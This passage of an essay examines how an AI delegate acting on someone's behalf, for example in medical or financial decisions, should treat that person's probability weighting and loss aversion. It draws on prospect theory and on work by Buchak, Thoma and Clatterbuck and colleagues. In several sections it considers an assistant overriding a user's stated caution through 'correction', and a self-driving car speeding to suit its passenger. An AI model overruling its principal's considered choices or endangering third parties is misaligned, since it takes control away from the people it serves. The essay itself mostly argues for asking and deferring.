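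Their model also suggests why people who expect extinction might do little about it. A higher risk of extinction makes the future less likely to arrive, which reduces the value of investing in it, including in its safety. This could apply to the voters who called extinction likely but didn't make AI a priority, although the poll contains no evidence that they reasoned this way.

Economists have used utility curvature to calculate how much extinction risk would be worth taking for faster growth. Growiec and Prettner use the function

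u(C) = (C^(1−θ) − 1) / (1 − θ)

where C is consumption as a multiple of the minimum needed to survive, a higher θ means more curvature, and extinction has a utility of 0. At θ = 1 the function becomes ln C. As a simplified example, suppose that consumption is 10 and an AI system would raise it to 100 at once, but might cause extinction immediately. At θ = 1, an expected-utility maximiser would accept a risk of up to 50%. At θ = 2, the limit is about 9%, because the extra consumption adds much less utility. If the person also weights probabilities according to the 1992 curve for losses, it falls to about 3.6%.

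The tolerable risk therefore depends heavily on both functions, and there is little evidence about either at this scale. Growiec and Prettner take their range for θ from studies of ordinary economic behaviour. They acknowledge that it may not describe humanity's willingness to risk extinction, and call this "uncharted territory".

The public's attitude to risk, even if measured well, might not determine which risks humanity takes. Growiec and Prettner expect that a few political leaders or heads of AI companies will probably decide whether to deploy the most powerful systems. They suggest that these people seem unusually willing to accept existential risk, but they base this on public appearances and careers, which are ambiguous in the same way as survey answers. An executive who deploys such a system may care less about extinction than most people do, think it less likely, or believe that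 a competitor would build the system anyway.

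## What a delegate should do with the estimate in high-stakes decisions

A delegate that has estimated someone's utility, probability weighting and loss aversion still has to decide which of these to act on. Suppose a man with a chronic illness has authorised an AI assistant to make medical decisions for him. He once told it that he was indifferent between living with the illness and having a treatment with a 90% chance of full health and a 10% chance of death. His doctors now offer one with an 80% chance of full health and a 20% chance of death, and the assistant must accept or refuse it.

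### Three policies

The assistant could copy the man's choices, but it would also copy any distortions and repeat his mistakes. He wanted at least a 90% chance of success, so an assistant that copied him would refuse. Copying requires only a good prediction of what he would do, and language models can already predict about three-quarters of people's choices between simple lotteries.

It could instead treat probability weighting and loss aversion as errors, work out how much he values each outcome without them, and choose the option with the highest expected utility. Or it could explain to him what copying and correcting would each do in his case, give him time to reflect, and follow his answer.

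Experiments haven't settled whether weighting is a mistake or a preference, so they can't choose between these policies for the assistant.

### How to correct an answer

Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001) worked out how to correct answers like the man's. Set the utility of full health at 1 and of death at 0, and let U be the utility of living with the illness. If he takes his present health as the reference point, the treatment offers a gain of 1 − U with probability p and a loss of U otherwise. Under prospect theory, he finds it exactly as good as staying as he is when the weighted gain equals the weighted loss:

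w⁺(p)(1 − U) = λw⁻(1 − p)U

Solving for U gives

U = w⁺(p) / (w⁺(p) + λw⁻(1 − p))

Under expected utility, the weights equal the probabilities and λ is 1, so U is simply p, or 0.90. With the 1992 parameters, the 90% chance of a gain gets a weight of 0.71, the 10% chance of a loss gets 0.17, and λ is 2.25. Then

U = 0.71 / (0.71 + 2.25 × 0.17) ≈ 0.65

The new treatment has an expected utility of 0.80. An assistant that takes the man's answer at face value will refuse it, because 0.80 is less than 0.90, while one that corrects his answer to 0.65 will accept it. The correction assumes that he asked for a 90% chance partly because he gave the 10% chance of death too much weight and counted the loss at more than twice its size.

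Bleichrodt and colleagues tested the correction on certainty equivalents and on matching probabilities like the man's 90%. Under expected utility, both should give the same utilities, but matching probabilities usually give higher ones. They asked the same people both kinds of question and analyzed the answers of 48 of them. When they corrected the answers using the amounts of probability weighting and loss aversion that prospect theory suggests, the discrepancy disappeared.

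The agreement between the two methods is good evidence that the correction removes a bias that depends on how the experimenter asks the questions. It doesn't show that the corrected number should guide a decision, since both methods could be wrong. The agreement is also for a group, where individual errors can cancel out.

A later experiment found a limit to the method. In *Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement Under Risk* (2007), Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues measured the utility of health states in five ways. Prospect theory fitted the answers better than expected utility overall, but the improvement came only from the three methods that compared a sure outcome with a gamble. It did no better on the two that compared one gamble with another.

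An assistant could therefore reduce the need for correction by asking a different question. It could ask what chance of full health, with death otherwise, would be as good as a 35% chance of living with the illness, with death otherwise. If the man says 23%, expected utility gives U = 0.23/0.35 ≈ 0.66. Loss aversion doesn't affect this estimate if he takes death as the reference point, because every other outcome is then a gain. Probability weighting still matters, and with the 1992 curve the same answer gives U ≈ 0.81. Bleichrodt and colleagues suspect that their participants distorted probabilities between 10% and 20% less than people usually do, which may be why expected utility worked as well.

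Corrected utilities may also apply only to risky decisions. *The predictive validity of prospect theory* (Abellan-Perpiñan, Bleichrodt and Pinto-Prades, 2009) found that corrected utilities predicted risky health choices better than uncorrected ones did, but were no better at predicting choices about outcomes at different times.

### How much the verdict depends on the parameters

The assistant doesn't know the man's own parameters. The table shows what his answer of 90% implies under different assumptions about them.

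| Assumed distortion in his answer | Utility of living with the illness | Treatment with an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | Refuse |
| 1992 weighting, no loss aversion | 0.81 | Refuse |
| No weighting, λ = 2.25 | 0.80 | Tie |
| 1992 weighting, λ = 1.5 | 0.74 | Accept |
| 1992 weighting, λ = 2.25 | 0.65 | Accept |
| 1992 weighting, λ = 5.5 | 0.43 | Accept |
| Meta-analytic averages, λ = 1.96 | 0.70 | Accept |

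Neither distortion is enough on its own to make the assistant accept, but with the 1992 weights, any λ above about 1.05 makes it accept. The middle half of the students whom Abdellaoui, Bleichrodt and L'Haridon tested had a λ between 1.5 and 5.5, so the assistant would accept for most plausible amounts of loss aversion. Researchers still dispute how stable λ is. Several papers have reported that loss aversion depends on context and vanishes at small stakes. Bleichrodt and L'Haridon (2023), in *Prospect theory's loss aversion is robust to stake size*, respond that those papers may define loss aversion in a way that confuses it with diminishing sensitivity and probability weighting.

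The reference point matters as much as the parameters. If the man takes death as his reference point and counts any survival as a gain, λ cancels and U is w⁺(0.90), or 0.71, so the assistant should still accept. If he was healthy until last year and still thinks of full health as normal, he counts every other outcome as a loss. Then λ cancels again, U is 1 − w⁻(0.10), or 0.83, and the assistant should refuse. Bleichrodt and colleagues cite several studies in which people answering this kind of question took the sure outcome as their reference point, as the correction assumes. But most of the students Harrison and Swarthout tested ignored the reference point the experimenters tried to give them.

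Correction becomes dangerous when the probabilities are very small. Suppose a woman would accept at most a one-in-a-million chance of death to cure a minor ailment. An assistant that corrected her answer with the 1992 parameters would accept a risk of up to 1 in 6,000 on her behalf. With Prelec's function at α = 0.65 and the same λ, it would accept up to 1 in 110. An assistant should not use an extrapolated curve to justify exposing someone to a risk thousands of times greater than the one they agreed to.

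### The case against correcting

Even with perfect estimates, removing probability weighting would be wrong if weighting is a reasonable part of how people pursue their goals. The philosopher Lara Buchak defends this view in *Risk and Rationality* (2013). Two people can agree about how good each outcome is and how likely it is, and still differ about strategy. One thinks that guaranteeing something fairly good is the better way to get what they want, while the other prefers to make something very good possible. Expected utility leaves no room for this difference because it considers only the average. In Buchak's theory, a gamble that pays x with probability p and otherwise a worse outcome y is worth

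u(y) + r(p)[u(x) − u(y)]

where r describes how much the person cares about the chance of doing better than the worst outcome. This has the same form as rank-based probability weighting. Ben, who weights p as p², would count as a cautious man with nothing to correct.

Buchak's theory gives an assistant a reason to respect probability weighting but not loss aversion, because it has no reference point and no loss-aversion parameter λ. If the man's true U is 0.65 and the 1992 weighting curve for gains serves as his risk function r, the assistant's decision depends on what it counts as part of his preferences.

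| What the assistant respects | Lowest chance of success it accepts |
|---|---|
| Weighting and loss aversion | 90% |
| Weighting only | 85% |
| Loss aversion only | 81% |
| Neither | 65% |

The assistant accepts the 80% treatment only if it treats both loss aversion and probability weighting as errors. Someone who is sure that loss aversion is a mistake but unsure about weighting has no firm basis for overruling the man. Buchak defends an attitude to risk that a person could hold, but a measured weighting curve may not reflect such an attitude. If the man overweights a 10% chance because he finds percentages hard to grasp, he has no strategy for the assistant to respect.

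Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden object more generally that corrections like this one assume an "inner rational agent", a consistent chooser inside each person whom psychological errors prevent from acting. If no such agent exists, removing the errors doesn't uncover anybody's preferences. The value of 0.65 for the man's life with the illness comes from combining his answer with other people's parameters, and he never thought of it that way himself. Sugden argues that public decision-makers should make their normative judgements explicit, so that these are not "disguised as apparently empirical claims about true preferences". An assistant that follows this advice will tell the man that it would accept the treatment because it regards part of his caution as an error, rather than claim that he really wants it.

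In *Merely Means Paternalist?* (2023), the philosopher Johanna Thoma objects to the correction on narrower grounds. Thoma grants that people ought to follow expected utility, that prospect theory describes them accurately, and that it is acceptable to help people pursue their own goals better. But Thoma doubts that the utility function in prospect theory measures what its proponents intend, and objects that the correction imposes risk neutrality.

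Ben's utility is linear, so removing his probability weighting raises the value of a coin flip for $100 from $25 to $50. But he could also satisfy expected utility by adopting Ann's square-root utility and giving up weighting, which would leave all his choices between single-prize lotteries unchanged. Expected utility theory allows either change. The correction makes the first, on the assumption that u measures how much Ben values money and that the rest of his caution is a mistake.

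Finally, the correction applies average parameters to individuals. Bleichrodt and colleagues note that every study of these parameters has found wide variation between people. If the man doesn't distort probabilities and isn't loss averse, his life with the illness really is worth 0.90 to him, and an assistant that corrects his answer will put him through a treatment he was right to refuse.

### Replies to the objections

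An assistant that doesn't correct the man's answer is also making assumptions. It assumes that λ is 1 and that he weights every probability correctly, and most estimates contradict both assumptions. His treatment can also then depend on how the question was asked. Bleichrodt and colleagues cite a 2005 study by Pinto-Prades and Abellan-Perpiñan in which the utility of the same health state ranged from 0.48 to 0.80 depending on the procedure. If the available treatment had a 65% chance of success, an assistant that used the uncorrected answers would accept it under one procedure and refuse it under another.

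This reply is a persuasive argument against calculating with uncorrected utilities, but a weaker one against copying the man's choices. An assistant that copies his choice about a very similar treatment doesn't need to know any utilities. It needs them only when the new decision differs from those it has seen.

The critique of the inner rational agent also has an answer. Thoma (2021), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, calls the critique powerful and responds by setting out different normative foundations for measuring welfare that are often only implicit in this field. A delegate can do without an inner agent by treating 0.65 as a guess about what the man would accept once he had seen how his answer came about. The guess can be wrong, because he can reject it. The 2001 proposal is close to this, since it recommends corrected utilities only when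 an interactive session with the person isn't possible.

### Representatives and tools

How much an assistant should defer may depend on its role. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) compares two models. A proxy agent represents its user, as a personal assistant or an estate executor does, and should reproduce that person's attitude to risk. An off-the-shelf tool exists to produce good outcomes. Its developers set its attitude to risk, usually by offering several versions for the user to choose from.

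One way to test people's intuitions is with a story about a cautious client whose financial adviser secretly makes a reckless bet with the client's retirement savings. The bet pays off, and the client ends up slightly richer than a safe investment would have made them. If the client has lost nothing of value, attitudes to risk are only a means to good outcomes, and a tool with a different attitude may serve them well. If the client has still lost something, they care about the risks themselves, and a proxy should respect that.

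Clatterbuck and colleagues favour the tool model, partly because they distrust the data that a proxy would need. They think actual behaviour is better evidence than hypothetical choices, and that people's general descriptions of themselves are better evidence than their choices between lotteries. In Holt and Laury's experiments, for example, people were more cautious when they played for real money than they had expected to be. A survey of 22,000 Germans by Dohmen and colleagues found that asking people how willing they were to take risks gave a fairly reliable estimate of their general tendency. Clatterbuck and colleagues therefore suggest asking users to rate their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10 and assigning them to one of five classes. An assistant might get the most cautious class to the airport six hours before an international flight, and the boldest class one hour before.

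This is sensible for choosing among ready-made products, but a single rating can't separate utility from probability weighting, so a delegate that relies on it can't correct for either. The rating may also be a poor guide to particular decisions. In a study by Fish and colleagues, a survey of risk attitudes explained less than 2% of the variation in how people rated advice.

The menu lets users see what they are choosing, an advantage that doesn't depend on measurement. Clatterbuck and colleagues take their example from the brokerage firm Charles Schwab, which compared three hypothetical portfolios from 1970 to 2014. In the conservative portfolio, $10,000 grew to about $390,000, with a maximum loss of 14%. In the aggressive one, it grew to about $892,000, with a maximum loss of 44%. The man with the illness could similarly decide for himself how much of his caution to keep. He would choose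 between an assistant that accepts treatments with at least a 90% chance of success and one that accepts them from 65%, after seeing how many patients out of a hundred would die under each.

### Defaults and duties to other people

When a delegate doesn't know its user's risk attitude, it needs a default. Buchak proposes assuming the most cautious attitude within reason. In her example, a carpool driver discovers that the back seat belts don't work. The driver needs the passengers' permission to drive them anyway, but not to fix the belts and arrive late, even if all the passengers would have preferred to take the risk.

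Clatterbuck and colleagues object that treating losses as more important than missed gains is itself a form of risk aversion, on the part of whoever sets the default. A client whose financial planner is overcautious loses a chance of higher returns, and has a real complaint even though nothing dramatic happened. Their objection is strongest for investments, where gains and losses are of the same kind. It is less convincing when the possible loss is death, which is irreversible, whereas a patient who refuses a treatment can often have it later.

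A user's risk attitude has less authority when other people bear the risk. Clatterbuck and colleagues give the example of a passenger who is very averse to being late. A self-driving car that adopts this aversion might calculate that driving 30 miles per hour over the limit gives the best chance of arriving on time, which would endanger everyone else on the road. Clatterbuck and colleagues argue that developers should limit the attitudes an AI agent can adopt, whatever its user prefers. A developer who never tests how an agent handles risk is negligent, and one who knows of an unreasonable risk and takes no precautions is reckless.

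The same limit should apply to correction. An assistant that corrects for a user's loss aversion takes more risks, and the people it endangers haven't agreed to them. Who should set the standard for such risks depends partly on how many decisions the system makes.

### One choice or many thousands

An attitude that seems reasonable in a single decision can look unreasonable when one system applies it everywhere. In an example from Clatterbuck and colleagues, many people would decline a coin flip that wins $1,000 or loses $750, but would be more willing to accept a hundred of them. Each flip gains $125 on average, so a hundred gain $12,500, and the chance of losing money overall is only about 7%.

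In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, Thoma applies this reasoning to decisions about saving lives. A rescue centre can send its team to one accident, where it will certainly save one person, or to another, where it has a 50% chance of saving three people and otherwise saves nobody. Many people would choose the certain rescue, and Thoma considers that neither irrational nor immoral. But if a designer has to decide 100 such independent cases at once, always choosing the certain rescue saves 100 people, while always gambling saves 150 on average, with less than a 0.5% chance of saving fewer than 100.

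In another example, a self-driving car can either stay in its lane, with a 0.3% chance of killing one person, or change lanes, with a 0.1% chance of killing two. A cautious driver might stay to rule out killing two people. Over 100,000 such situations, staying would kill about 300 people and changing lanes about 200.

Thoma's moral proxy problem is the question of whom an AI system should act for. If it acts for the individuals who would otherwise have made each decision, it should sometimes be risk averse, as they are, but if it acts for the designers or regulators who control all the decisions together, it should be risk neutral in each one. Copying individuals' caution would almost certainly lead to more deaths in total. Imposing risk neutrality gives companies and governments control over choices that people used to make for themselves, and may leave a car's owner feeling responsible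 for a decision they would never have made. Thoma doesn't think designers and users can avoid the problem by sharing responsibility, because the two perspectives sometimes require the system to be programmed differently.

The argument for risk neutrality relies on the decisions being independent, and decisions by copies of one system may not be. If a developer uses the wrong λ for every user, the errors are all in the same direction and don't average out. If a million financial assistants buy the same shares, they will all lose money in the same crash. So although a system that makes many decisions can be less cautious about ordinary bad luck, it should be more cautious about its own assumptions.

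Making the same choice for many patients also doesn't determine what an outcome is worth to them. If an assistant accepted the 80% treatment for 1,000 patients like the man with the illness, about 800 would recover and 200 would die, usually give or take no more than 25. That is better than leaving all 1,000 as they are if life with the illness is worth 0.65 to each of them, but worse if it is worth 0.90. Each patient also takes the risk only once, and the recovery of 800 strangers doesn't compensate someone who dies. Thoma's argument is strongest when a system spreads risk over the public, as in traffic and rescue. The case for acting on a user's risk attitude is better when that user alone bears the consequences.

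### When to act and when to ask

These arguments don't show that one policy is right for every decision, but a delegate can often act without knowing which policy is right. If the chance of success is above 90%, the treatment is the better choice according to the man's own answer and every version of the correction in the table. If the chance is below 43%, it is the worse choice according to all of them, even with λ at 5.5. In both cases the assistant can decide without asking him, provided it trusts his original answer and his circumstances haven't changed. Between those figures, the decision depends on his parameters or on which of them should count, so the assistant should ask him.

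That leaves a wide range, and a delegate that asked about everything would be of little use. It can weigh the cost of a question against the benefit by keeping several estimates in play instead of acting on the best one. Suppose the assistant gives a 60% probability to the man having the median distortions and a 40% probability to his having none, and for the moment treats distortions as errors. Accepting the 80% treatment gains 0.15 in the first case and loses 0.10 in the second, so on average it gains

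0.6 × 0.15 − 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.05

If the assistant could find out which case it was in, it would accept only in the first, for an average gain of 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09. The answer is therefore worth 0.04, or 4% of the difference between death and full health, which easily justifies a conversation. The same 4% of the difference between a good restaurant and a mediocre one would not justify interrupting someone at work. If the assistant were less than 40% confident that he had the median distortions, its best guess would be too weak to act on, and it should refuse the treatment even if distortions are errors.

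Clatterbuck and colleagues argue that a user's approval of an agent's plan is genuine only if the user has the relevant details and enough time and attention to consider them. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car in the United States alerted its human supervisor 0.2 seconds before it hit and killed a pedestrian. Clatterbuck and colleagues warn that developers may be tempted to avoid liability by having users approve an agent's plans at the last second.

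So the assistant should ask the man with the illness about the treatment before an emergency. It should describe the treatment both as 80 recoveries in 100 and as 20 deaths in 100, since describing only one may move his reference point. It should tell him that his earlier answer implies refusing the treatment, that a common correction implies accepting it, and which parts of his caution the correction would remove. It should give him the arguments for both sides, since people sometimes change their minds after hearing only one, and ask him again on another day. If he still requires a 90% chance of recovery, the assistant should refuse the treatment on his behalf, because he has considered and rejected the case for correction, and an average of other people's parameters is no reason to overrule him.

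Sometimes a delegate can't ask the person it acts for. Suppose the assistant can't reach the woman who owns a share in her friend's company, and a $7,000 offer for the share expires tonight. The assistant should first ask the buyer for another day. If the buyer refuses, it can compare the two possible mistakes. With the 1992 medians, selling would cost her about $3,000 if her weighting counts, and keeping the share would cost her about $3,700 if it doesn't. With the newer averages, keeping it would cost her between $2,900 and $5,900. The assistant should therefore sell unless it is at least about 50% confident that the 1992 medians describe her and that her weighting should count. Her weekly lottery ticket is only weak evidence that she overweights small chances. Buchak's cautious default also favours selling. Once the assistant can reach her, it should tell her why it sold and ask how she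 wants it to treat long shots in future.
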